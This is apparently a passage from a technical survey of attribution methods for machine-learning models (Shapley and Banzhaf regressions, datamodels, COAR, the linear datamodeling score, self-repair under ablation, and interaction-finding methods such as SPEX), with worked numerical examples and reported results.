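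where the sum runs over subsets and μ(S) is the weight that she gives to getting subset S right. The amounts β_i are the scores. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that several familiar scores are solutions to this one problem with different weights.

If every subset has the same weight, the solution is the Banzhaf value. Each element is present in half of the subsets, independently of the other elements, so the best β_i is the average output with i present minus the average output with i absent. In the running example, the outputs with A are 6, 6, 8 and 8, which average 7. The outputs without A are 0, 6, 2 and 8, which average 4, so the difference is 3. Each subset without A matches one that differs only by including A, so this difference equals the average of A's gains.

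*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits Hammer and Holzman with this result, but *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) says that Hammer and Holzman covered only outputs that are always 0 or 1 and never fall when an element is added. Covert and colleagues include a proof in their work on removal.

The constant β_0 is the average output minus half the sum of the scores, which is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. The fitted formula is therefore

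u = 1.5 + 3A + 3B + 2C,

where each letter is 1 if the element is present and 0 if not. It predicts 9.5 for the full set, although the true output is 8, and 1.5 for the empty set, although the true output is 0. In fact, every one of the eight predictions is wrong by exactly 1.5. No weighted sum can do better overall, because it has to add 3 for B whether or not A is already there.

### The weights that give Shapley values

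SHAP's weights, known as the Shapley kernel, are

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [ (number of subsets of size |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ].

For the empty and full sets, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes requiring the surrogate to match these two outputs exactly, so β_0 = v(∅) and the scores add up to v(all) − v(∅). The finite weights apply to all other subsets. With ten elements, a one-element subset has a weight of 0.1 and a five-element subset has a weight of about 0.0014, so the same error counts 70 times as much on the smaller subset.

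In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee proved that the solution under these weights is the set of Shapley values. They called this method Kernel SHAP.

In the running example, the six remaining subsets all have a weight of ⅓, so the only change from the previous fit is the two exact matches. The solution is

u = 0 + 3A + 3B + 2C.

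The scores are the same as before, but the constant is different. This version is exact on the empty set, the full set, {C} and {A, B}. It is wrong by 3 on each of the other four subsets, so its total squared error is 36, compared with 18 for the equal-weight fit.

With three interchangeable elements, the scores differ too. The Shapley fit is 2A + 2B + 2C. It correctly gives 0 for the empty set and 6 for the full set, but it predicts only 2 for a single element, when the actual output is 6. The Banzhaf fit is 3 + 1.5A + 1.5B + 1.5C. It predicts 4.5 for a single element and is exactly right for a pair, at 6, but it misses the full set by 1.5 and the empty set by 3. Its total squared error is 18, compared with 60 for the Shapley fit. The Shapley fit therefore exactly matches the output the investigator set out to explain, while the Banzhaf fit is more accurate across subsets in general.

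Requiring the scores in the Banzhaf regression to add up to the exact total would produce some other score, because Banzhaf values don't generally add up to that total. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) notes this when it compares the two regressions for training data.

### LIME, and why the weights matter

LIME, which predates SHAP, also fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for randomly masked versions of one input. To describe how the model behaves near that input, LIME gives more weight in the fit to masked versions closer to the original, usually through an exponential function of the distance.

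*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) finds that different sensible weightings can give quite different scores. For example, LIME's usual weights and the Shapley kernel divide up non-linear effects differently.

In the running example, the choice of weights changes the ranking. Suppose each additional removal cuts a mask's weight to a third, so the full set has a weight of 1, a set with one element missing has a weight of ⅓, and so on. This is equivalent to keeping each element with a probability of ¾. B is then missing only a quarter of the time, so A's score is 6 × ¼ = 1.5, and so is B's. C's score is still 2. C now ranks above A and B, which were ahead of it under equal weights, even though the model and the eight outputs are the same.

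Both rankings are valid, but they answer different questions. If the investigator wants to know what small changes to this input would do, C matters more, because a small change will rarely remove both A and B. If she wants to know what produced the output, A and B matter more. The trouble with LIME is that users tend to use the software's default weighting, which determines the ranking they get, instead of choosing a weighting that suits their question.

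RISE skips the regression and scores each patch by averaging the output over the masks that left it visible. If the masks keep each element half the time, the scores in the example are 7 for A, 7 for B and 6.5 for C. Each score is the overall average of 5.5 plus half the element's Banzhaf value, so the ranking matches the Banzhaf ranking. But an element that does nothing would score 5.5 rather than 0, so only the differences between RISE scores are informative.

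### The same regression for training data and components

Datamodels apply the regression to training examples and COAR applies it to components. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For each test image, they recorded the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. They then fitted one weight per training image to predict that margin. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) used the same margin for COAR, but measured it while switching off random components of a trained network.

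| | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a mask records | Which regions, words or columns of one input stay | Which training examples stay | Which filters or rows of weights stay; the rest become zero |
| How masks are drawn | At random, with more weight near the original input | Random subsets of fixed size, usually half the data | Random subsets that remove a fixed 5% or 10% of components |
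| Number of evaluations | Set by the user; one run of the model each | 300,000 trainings for CIFAR-10 | 50,000 to 200,000 runs per input |
| Regularisation | A complexity penalty set by the user | L1 penalty, tuned for each test image | None in the stated regression |

An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the error, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Datamodels need a penalty like this because their regression estimates 50,000 weights from only 300,000 noisy outputs. Without the penalty, the formula fitted the subsets it had seen but predicted new ones badly. Even with all 300,000 models, its error was larger than that of a formula fitted with a well-chosen penalty on 10,000 models. COAR uses a single trained network, so its outputs contain no noise from retraining. That probably makes the penalty less necessary, although COAR's largest regression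 has only about 2.4 runs per weight.

Datamodels would take too much compute to be practical for a large model, but here each classifier took 17 seconds to train, and a machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 a day. Ilyas and colleagues also reused the same classifiers for every test image, so only the regression had to be repeated.

The choice of mask determines what the weights estimate. Ignoring the penalty, masks that keep a random half of the elements give weights close to Banzhaf values, and COAR's masks give weights close to weighted Banzhaf values with p = 0.9 or 0.95. A network with half its filters set to zero probably produces outputs that aren't worth predicting, which would be a good reason for Shah and colleagues to remove so little.

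When every subset has the same size, adding 1 to every weight and lowering the constant to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. The runs therefore show how the elements' scores compare, but not their absolute size.

### Testing the scores on new subsets

A fitted formula predicts the output for any subset of elements, so the investigator can test it on subsets that weren't used in the fit. She measures the output for each one and compares it with the prediction, which is the constant plus the scores of the elements present. The usual summary is the correlation between the predicted and measured outputs. This held-out prediction test works for any set of scores, including those that didn't come from a regression.

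In the running example, with all eight subsets as the test, predictions from the fitted scores 3, 3 and 2 correlate at 0.84 with the true outputs, even though every prediction is off by 1.5. Predictions from the leave-one-out scores 0, 0 and 2 correlate at only 0.36.

Shah and colleagues found a similar gap in real networks. For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, they removed a random 5% of the filters at a time, or about 1,100. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured margins, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out scores, the best of the four alternatives. COAR still did better with a fifth of its data, or 20,000 runs, which is fewer than the 22,720 runs that leave-one-out scoring needs, so its advantage doesn't come simply from using more runs. Leave-one-out scores probably do worse because removing one filter from an intact network reveals little about what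 that filter does when a thousand others are missing.

For a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, COAR's correlation was 0.74 when the test removed 10% of the filters, the same share as in the fit. It fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. For language models with 2.5% of the components removed, the correlation was 0.85 for GPT-2 on short children's stories and 0.66 for Phi-2 on yes-or-no reading questions.

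Ilyas and colleagues had reported a correlation above 0.99 for datamodels on CIFAR-10 two years earlier. Their figure pools all the test images, whereas COAR's is a correlation within each input, averaged over inputs, so comparing them doesn't show that the effects of training data are easier to combine than those of components. Pooling can raise the correlation because easy images have large margins and hard images have small ones, whatever the training subset. Suppose the average margin varies between images with a standard deviation of 4, and the choice of subset moves any one image's margin by a standard deviation of 0.5. A formula that predicted each image's average and ignored the subset would then have a pooled correlation of 0.99.

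These numbers are invented. Ilyas and colleagues show three individual images for which the predictions follow the subset closely. They also compared each prediction with the average of 100 retrainings on the same subset, which removes most of the noise. So the datamodels may well be very accurate, but a pooled correlation can't establish that.

### Subsets chosen on purpose

People usually want to know the effect of deleting particular training examples rather than a random half of the dataset. Ilyas and colleagues therefore removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen training images at a time, such as those with the highest weights for a given test image or those that looked most like it. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a dataset of satellite photographs. These figures are also pooled across removals of very different sizes, but the test is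 harder because the formula was not fitted to subsets like these.

The weights also helped find fragile predictions. For each of 300 test images, the researchers looked for a small group of training images whose removal would make the classifier get the test image wrong. Removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough for about half of the test images. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best alternative method needed more than 600. When the researchers retrained without the chosen images, the answer changed as predicted in more than 90% of cases.

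Shah and colleagues ran the equivalent test for components. To make a classifier forget the class "chain-link fence", they looked for filters with much higher scores on pictures of that class than on others. Setting eight of the 22,720 filters to zero reduced accuracy on the class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy unchanged. In another experiment, they trained a network on data in which half of the aeroplane pictures contained a small blue square. Adding the square to other pictures then made the network misclassify them. Setting 25 filters to zero raised accuracy on pictures with the square from 37% to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most one percentage point.

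These edits are better evidence than a correlation because they show that the scores can identify a few elements with a specific effect. Shah and colleagues caution that the scores predict the effect of setting weights to zero, which also moves the network's activations off-distribution.

### The linear datamodeling score

In data attribution, the held-out prediction test has become a standard benchmark called the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It comes from the 2023 paper on TRAK, a gradient-based method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define it as follows:

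1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on a test input.
3. For the same test input, add up the scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the sums and the averaged outputs, then average it over the test inputs.

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the subsets, so it doesn't matter whether the scores have the right scale or add up to a sensible total.

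The result is usually too low. Let ρ be the correlation with the true average output, R the number of models trained per subset, and λ the variance that comes from the seed divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. Vary and colleagues show that the measured correlation is then

ρ / √(1 + λ/R).

They derive this for Pearson correlation, and it holds approximately for Spearman's. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, they estimate a typical λ of 3.43, so even perfect scores would reach an LDS of only 0.77 with five models per subset, and 0.48 with one. For a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, λ is only 0.19, and perfect scores would reach 0.98 with five models. An LDS of 0.4 on one task may therefore represent better attribution than 0.45 on another.

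Using few subsets also lowers the score. If the true value is 0.5 and the data are roughly normally distributed, four subsets give about 0.41 on average and 32 give about 0.49. Vary and colleagues correct both errors. They estimate λ from the spread between seeds, which takes only two models per subset, and use a known formula to remove the effect of having few subsets. With that second correction, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it.

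### What the test can't reward

No correction helps if adding up individual scores is the wrong way to make the prediction. *GRASP* (2026) raises the same objection to adding scores as Tailor and colleagues did, and calls the practice brittle for collections that contain duplicates and clusters of similar documents.

A more extreme case has four elements and an output of 6 if A and B are both present, or if C and D are, and 0 otherwise. All four play the same role, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. Among subsets of two, the true output is 6 for {A, B} and {C, D} and 0 for the other four pairs, but the scores always add up to 3. Correlation with a constant prediction is undefined, so the LDS is undefined too, even though the Shapley values are exactly right. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes this point to argue that when a model includes interaction terms,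 the test should use its direct prediction for each subset, which could be perfect in this example.

Random subsets can also hide the effect an investigator is looking for. Suppose 1,000 training pictures show a certain painting style and a model needs only 100 of them to learn it. A random half of the data will contain about 500, so every model in the test learns the style and the output hardly changes. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) gives this as a reason for not using the LDS to find which pictures support a particular aspect of a generated image. The pictures the model learned the style from would all get scores near zero, and those scores would count as accurate in the test.

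## What do single scores miss when elements back each other up or act only together?

A score describes one element at a time, but an element's effect often depends on which others are present. In the three-element example, A's Shapley value of 3 is more informative than its leave-one-out score of 0. But A never adds 3 to anything, and the score doesn't show that B could replace it.

### Two causes, one effect

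Philosophers of causation have long discussed this problem. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one throw at a time makes it seem that neither throw broke the bottle. This is overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each is enough by itself.

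Preemption is slightly different. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown. Mueller says that simple ablation finds the cause that acted but not the backup, which is true only if the backup is weaker. Suppose A normally supplies 6 points and keeps B inactive, and B supplies 4 points when A is gone. Removing A then loses 2 points, and removing B loses none. If B could supply all 6, removing either one alone would change nothing.

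Both patterns can arise in inputs, training data and internal parts. For example, when a prompt states the same fact twice, each statement can back up the other. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, found a similar overlap in a photograph that a vision-language model described as a dog playing with a basketball. The combined effect of patches showing different parts of the dog was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

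*ProxySPEX* reports the same among training examples, for groups of very similar CIFAR-10 pictures. Such duplicates probably involve some preemption too. Once a model has learned from one copy, its error on the other is small, so the second copy hardly changes the parameters, though it would change them more if the first were absent.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit are an example of preemption among components. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, although looser redundancy is common. For instance, engineers can often remove many of a network's parameters without hurting its performance much.

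Ablating one element at a time keeps the search manageable but can miss some causes. Mueller objects to accepting this tradeoff because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case single ablations would consistently miss those kinds.

Another reply is that causes in a network are a matter of degree, so a redundant component should still get a small score. Suppose either of two neurons alone can raise a later activation to 0.9, and both together raise it to 1. Removing one then lowers the activation by 0.1. But researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and both neurons could fall below it.

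### When the rest of the model responds

Self-repair makes these problems worse, because the other components change their behaviour after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They calculated it by converting that output straight into logits.
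- The total effect is how much the logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For example, if a layer directly adds 3 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 1, the other layers must have made up the remaining 2.

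To find out which layers compensated for an ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues compared every layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more. The other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

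The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, so dropout cannot have taught it to cope with missing parts. The repair was incomplete, since ablation still lowered the logit on average. McGrath and colleagues called their individual examples "largely anecdotal" and then analysed a full dataset.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to normalisation in a broader 2024 study, according to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). A transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size before producing the logits, so if an ablation shrinks the stream, everything left in it has a larger effect on the logits. They traced another part to a few late neurons that oppose an earlier head, and oppose it less when it is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

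### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. In their account, the compensating parts counteract the ablated part in the intact model, in proportion to its signal, rather than switching on after an ablation. When the signal disappears, so does the counteraction. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states, so the researchers varied the ablation's strength.

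They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged statements as true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. The output measure was the average logit of the words for the right answer minus the average logit of the words for the wrong answer. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activation with its activation from the partner statement reduced the output measure by 53 to 57%.

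Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. The ablation's dose, λ, sets the activation to

a(λ) = m + λ × (a − a′) / 2.

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint value, which doesn't distinguish the two statements. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value, so its signal is reversed.

Ordinary ablations also have a dose on this scale, but the investigator doesn't choose it. Suppose a = 4 and a′ = −2, so a(λ) = 1 + 3λ. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −⅓, which slightly reverses the signal. For another pair with activations of 1.5 and 0.5, a(λ) = 1 + 0.5λ, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal at twice its normal strength. Ahmad and colleagues say that earlier studies measured repair at uncontrolled doses like these.

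They then measured how much each later unit contributes at a given dose. With the core at dose λ, they replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirrored dose, and recorded the fall in the output measure. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is its response to the core. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The unit contributes −2 in the intact model, which opposes the right answer, and +1 at λ = 0. Someone who saw only these two values might think a backup had switched on.

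The researchers tested units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The core could influence 81 of these units. Of those 81, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 as relays. To check that the responses were linear, they fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

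The count of 68 shows that most of the units respond to the core, but not that they respond in a straight line, since a curved response can also have a reliable slope. The half-doses test for straightness. They make a sudden switch unlikely, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well. Because the responses level off beyond a dose of −1, Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1.

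A unit can also have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the intact model. If own is 3 and γ is −1, the unit contributes 2 when the core is intact and 3 when the core's signal is gone. It counts as a counterweight, although most people would call it a backup. So some of the 52 counterweights may not have been lowering the output measure in the intact model.

Some other evidence supports the proposal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers checked. On GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes. The researchers could also partly predict the size of a slope from the model's weights, by comparing what the core writes to the residual stream with what the unit reads from it (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82). This comparison doesn't predict the slope's sign. It also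 predicted a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted slope size, so it isn't specific to repair.

The main study covers one task, one position in the text, and only units selected by the words they promote or suppress. The ratio of counterweights to relays could be quite different among other units. It is still unclear whether the law holds when a model writes longer answers.

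### Measuring an interaction

Redundancy and repair both make a joint effect differ from the sum of the separate ones. The difference is the interaction. For two elements it is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅),

where v(AB) is the output with only A and B in place. In the running example, this is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6 for A and B. For A and C it is 8 − 6 − 2 + 0 = 0, since C adds 2 whether A is there or not.

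Elements interact positively when they do more together than separately. Kang and colleagues give an example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the sentence from praise into criticism. When words are scored singly, both "never" and "fails" are credited for the positive judgement, although neither word is positive alone.

Averaging over subsets doesn't solve the problem. In each row of this table, the output is 0 with neither element and 6 with both.

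| Arrangement | v(A) and v(B) | Interaction | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 6 and 6 | −6 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| Each adds half | 3 and 3 | 0 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Both are needed | 0 and 0 | 6 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |

The Shapley values are identical in all three cases, even though removing A leaves the output unchanged in the first and eliminates it in the last. Someone with only these scores couldn't tell which arrangement the model used.

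The same idea extends to any number of elements. One can write the output for a subset S as a sum of terms,

v(S) = Σ w(T), with T running over every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself.

The term w(T) is the part of T's joint effect that its smaller subsets don't account for. In the running example, w(A) = 6, w(B) = 6, w(C) = 2 and w(AB) = −6, while the other four terms are zero. When all three elements are present, the terms add up to 6 + 6 + 2 − 6 = 8.

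The single scores differ because they count the terms of this expansion differently. Removing an element removes every term that includes it, so A's leave-one-out score is 6 − 6 = 0. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the elements in it, so A gets 6 − 3 = 3.

With n elements there are 2^n terms, because each element can be either in or out of T. A shorter formula won't work in general, because the 2^n subsets could have any outputs, and reproducing that many unrelated numbers takes the same number of terms. Twenty elements give more than a million terms. Including only small groups doesn't help much with long inputs, since 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

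### The interaction inside a patching score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that an interaction can affect a score even when the investigator patches only one component. Let A be the component, and let B be everything else that differs between the clean and corrupted runs and can reach the output without passing through A. The four outputs in the formula are then familiar ones:

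- v(AB) comes from the clean run;
- v(B) comes from the clean run with the component corrupted;
- v(A) comes from the corrupted run with the component restored;
- v(∅) comes from the corrupted run.

Corrupting component A measures v(AB) − v(B), while restoring it measures v(A) − v(∅). The first score minus the second is the interaction between A and B.

The effect of restoring a component can differ greatly from the effect of corrupting it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small's name task on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using unrelated names for the corrupted runs. Restoring one name mover head, L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9), raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction, which is the corrupting effect minus the restoring effect, is −2.281. L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads when scored by restoring and twelfth when scored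 by corrupting.

The researchers call the restoring score "pure" and treat the corrupting score as that score plus an interaction. This is partly a convention, because one could equally start with the corrupting score and subtract the interaction. Both scores depend on the head's surroundings, since restoring measures its effect when the other parts are corrupted and corrupting measures it when they are clean.

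They also prove that the interaction depends on how far the component's activation moves between the two runs, how far the rest moves, and how curved the later computation is. There is no interaction if later layers add the two contributions, but there can be a large one if they multiply them. Suppose the component's value rises from 0 to 2, the rest rises from 0 to 3, and the output is their product. Corrupting the component alone lowers the output from 6 to 0, but restoring it alone leaves the output at 0, since 2 × 0 = 0.

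This helps explain why the problem is easy to overlook. In a test of whether GPT-2 small uses "is" or "are" correctly, the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word, and the two rankings of heads correlated at 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.509 with unrelated names, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

Benchmarks built from artificial transformers can also hide the problem. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on small programs that software has converted into transformers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these programs, and in 99 of them the interactions were practically zero for every component. A method could therefore do well on these programs without being able to handle interactions in a real model.

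### Why the obvious remedies fall short

On the name task, an investigator who uses only restoring scores to avoid interactions will miss most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Ranking by corrupting put all nine of these heads in the top 26, but ranking by restoring left out eight of them. Their signals are useful only in combination with other heads, which are still corrupted when the investigator restores one head alone.

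Another option is to use more similar prompts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of using unrelated ones, the correlation between the rankings rose to 0.919. But both prompts now repeated a name, so the heads that detect repetition had less to distinguish. All four induction heads would drop out of the top 26 even when ranked by corrupting, including one that had ranked second with unrelated names. The interaction shrank only because the test no longer exposed part of the mechanism.

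Mueller recommends testing each component both by corrupting it and by restoring it, and keeping it if either test gives a large effect. This would find L9H9 and the heads that detect repetition. It would probably miss L10H2, a real backup head that scores 0.05 when corrupted and about 0.12 when restored. L10H2's effect rose to 0.31 after Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers.

The two scores can also suggest a backup relationship that isn't there. Four of the heads that Wang and colleagues classed as backups behave much like name movers. All four score higher by restoring than by corrupting, as they would if the name movers normally made them redundant. But ablating the name movers changed the effect of three of them by at most 0.02. Many other things have also changed in the run where restoring takes place, so the difference between these three heads' scores must come mostly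 from something other than redundancy with the name movers.

Head L11H2 fits the idea that backups are counterweights well, because it lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are removed. L10H2 fits less well, because it already raises the logit difference slightly in the intact model. Different backup heads may therefore work in different ways, although this test compares only two states and cannot show whether the relationship is linear.

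The remaining option is to patch whole groups, but a group's score then includes interactions among its members. Ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 together lowered it by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit help when it is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is gone. Neither group's score alone would reveal this. A full account of interactions within the circuit would have 2^26 terms, or about 67 million.

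Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should study interactions rather than try to eliminate them, because their signs and sizes can be clues to what a head does. They could check this on the name task because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by ablating groups. In a less familiar circuit, researchers might use interactions to choose which groups to test, but they would still need to run the tests.

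### Finding the few interactions that matter

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, avoids checking every possible group by assuming that only a few interactions are large (sparsity) and that each large interaction involves only a few elements, usually no more than five (low order).

SPEX uses a different expansion of the output, called a Fourier transform:

v(S) = Σ ± F(T), with T running over all subsets of the elements.

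The sign is plus if S contains an even number of T's members and minus if odd. In the running example, F is 5.5 for the empty set, −1.5 for each of A, B and {A, B}, −1 for C, and zero for the other three sets. When only A is in place, the terms for A and {A, B} change sign, so the output is 5.5 + 1.5 − 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 6.

In this form, each term affects every output by the same amount. This is why the best equal-weight linear surrogate, which had no term for {A, B}, was wrong by exactly 1.5 on all eight subsets. It also means each run of the model provides information about every term, so averaging over many runs reduces the noise. In the earlier expansion, a five-element term adds and subtracts 32 separate outputs, and their noise accumulates.

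The method then works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on 256 masks, chosen so that the terms fall into 256 groups and the outputs reveal the total of each group. If few terms are large, most groups contain at most one large term.
2. Choose some elements and flip them in every mask, removing them where they were present and restoring them where they were absent. Run the model again. A term changes sign if it includes an odd number of the flipped elements.
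3. Repeat with other sets of flipped elements, and use the pattern of sign changes to work out which elements the large term contains.
4. Do the same with two more random groupings, because large terms that share a group in one grouping will usually be in different groups in another. Subtract each term found and look again.

With three elements, the third step is easy. If a group's total changes sign when A is flipped and when B is flipped, but not when C is, the large term must be {A, B}. Flipping 1,000 elements one at a time would take too long, so SPEX flips sets of elements together. It chooses the sets using a BCH code, a standard way of correcting errors in transmitted messages. With about 50 flips for 1,000 elements, the code gives every group of up to five elements a different pattern of sign changes. The total is about 3 × 256 × 50 = 38,400 runs, far fewer than the number of possible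 groups but still too many for a large model.

ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it adds a third assumption, called hierarchy, that if a group of elements has a large interaction, its smaller subsets usually do too. The researchers checked this on film reviews and captioned photographs. When they removed one element at a time from the groups with the largest interactions, on average more than 80% of the resulting subsets also had interactions among the largest.

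The method runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are decision trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree splits the masks by whether one element is present, then splits each branch by another element, so it can find a pair more easily if one of the two elements has an effect alone. An exact calculation converts the trees into Fourier terms, and about 200 terms kept nearly all the accuracy.

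These assumptions can fail. In simulations, the trees did worse when five elements interacted but their smaller subsets had no effect. Heavy repetition can also violate the assumptions. Suppose an output is 6 if any of ten interchangeable sentences is present. The Fourier transform then has 1,023 terms besides the constant, each with a size of only about 0.006, so the interactions are neither few nor confined to small groups. A random mask that keeps each sentence half the time removes all ten only once in 1,024 runs. SPEX and ProxySPEX could both miss the dependence completely, and the mistake would barely affect their scores on a held-out prediction test with random masks.

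### Results for prompts, photographs and attention heads

Most of the evidence comes from long inputs. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on two sets of questions about written passages. On long inputs, its predictions for new random masks were up to 20% more accurate than those from single scores. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more accurate than a weighted sum of single scores across four datasets, including captioned photographs. Removing the features that ProxySPEX identified also changed the output over 20% more than removing those with the highest single scores.

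On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many runs, but it was only about three times as fast on the reviews and five times as fast on the captions.

Interactions can also suggest what to change in a prompt. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley", but Butler and colleagues report that replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the error rate to nearly zero.

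This fits the idea that the model recognised the puzzle and gave the usual answer. It is also a better test than predicting outputs for random masks, because the new prompt is still ordinary English. Replacing four other words would be a useful control, since changing more of a memorised text might disrupt the memory regardless of which words are changed.

For training data, the researchers applied ProxySPEX to the 300,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues had already trained, and looked for the strongest interactions for 60 test pictures. In one case of redundancy, a group of dog pictures with similar outlines strongly affected the classification of a horse. In a case of positive interaction, pictures of a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle together helped the model classify a car.

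These examples don't measure how much the interactions improve prediction. *ProxySPEX* also acknowledges that its rule for separating redundant from cooperative groups is imperfect, and that one group labeled cooperative contained redundant pictures of birds. Retraining without each picture in a group, and then without all of them, would directly check whether the pictures are redundant or cooperative.

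To study model components, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 231 multiple-choice questions about American history. They took three layers at a time, which together have 96 attention heads, and measured accuracy on 120 of the questions while keeping only a random subset of those heads, repeating this for 5,000 subsets. This took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They used the results to choose which heads to keep, then tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions.

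Butler and colleagues found that, at every level of pruning they tried, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by single scores or the best of 5,000 random subsets. They also report that pruning sometimes improved on the full model. With only 111 test questions, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

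Interactions were also stronger in the later layers, mainly between heads in the same layer. Some of the interaction within a layer may come from the ablation itself. After setting heads to zero, the researchers scaled up the layer's remaining attention output, doubling it if half the heads were left. Each head's contribution therefore depended on how many others in its layer remained, which creates an interaction even if the heads otherwise work independently. The scaling was the same in early and late layers, so it doesn't by itself explain why the interactions grew with depth.

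## What does it cost, and how far can the number of perturbations be cut?

The compute needed for an attribution is the number of perturbed runs multiplied by the compute per run. A run can be a single pass through a trained model or a whole round of training, so a method that is routine for prompts can take far too much compute for training data.

### The price of one run

Passing a text of T tokens through a language model with P parameters (a forward pass) takes about 2PT arithmetic operations, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this estimate to compare attribution methods. Training is usually estimated to take 6 operations per parameter per token, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

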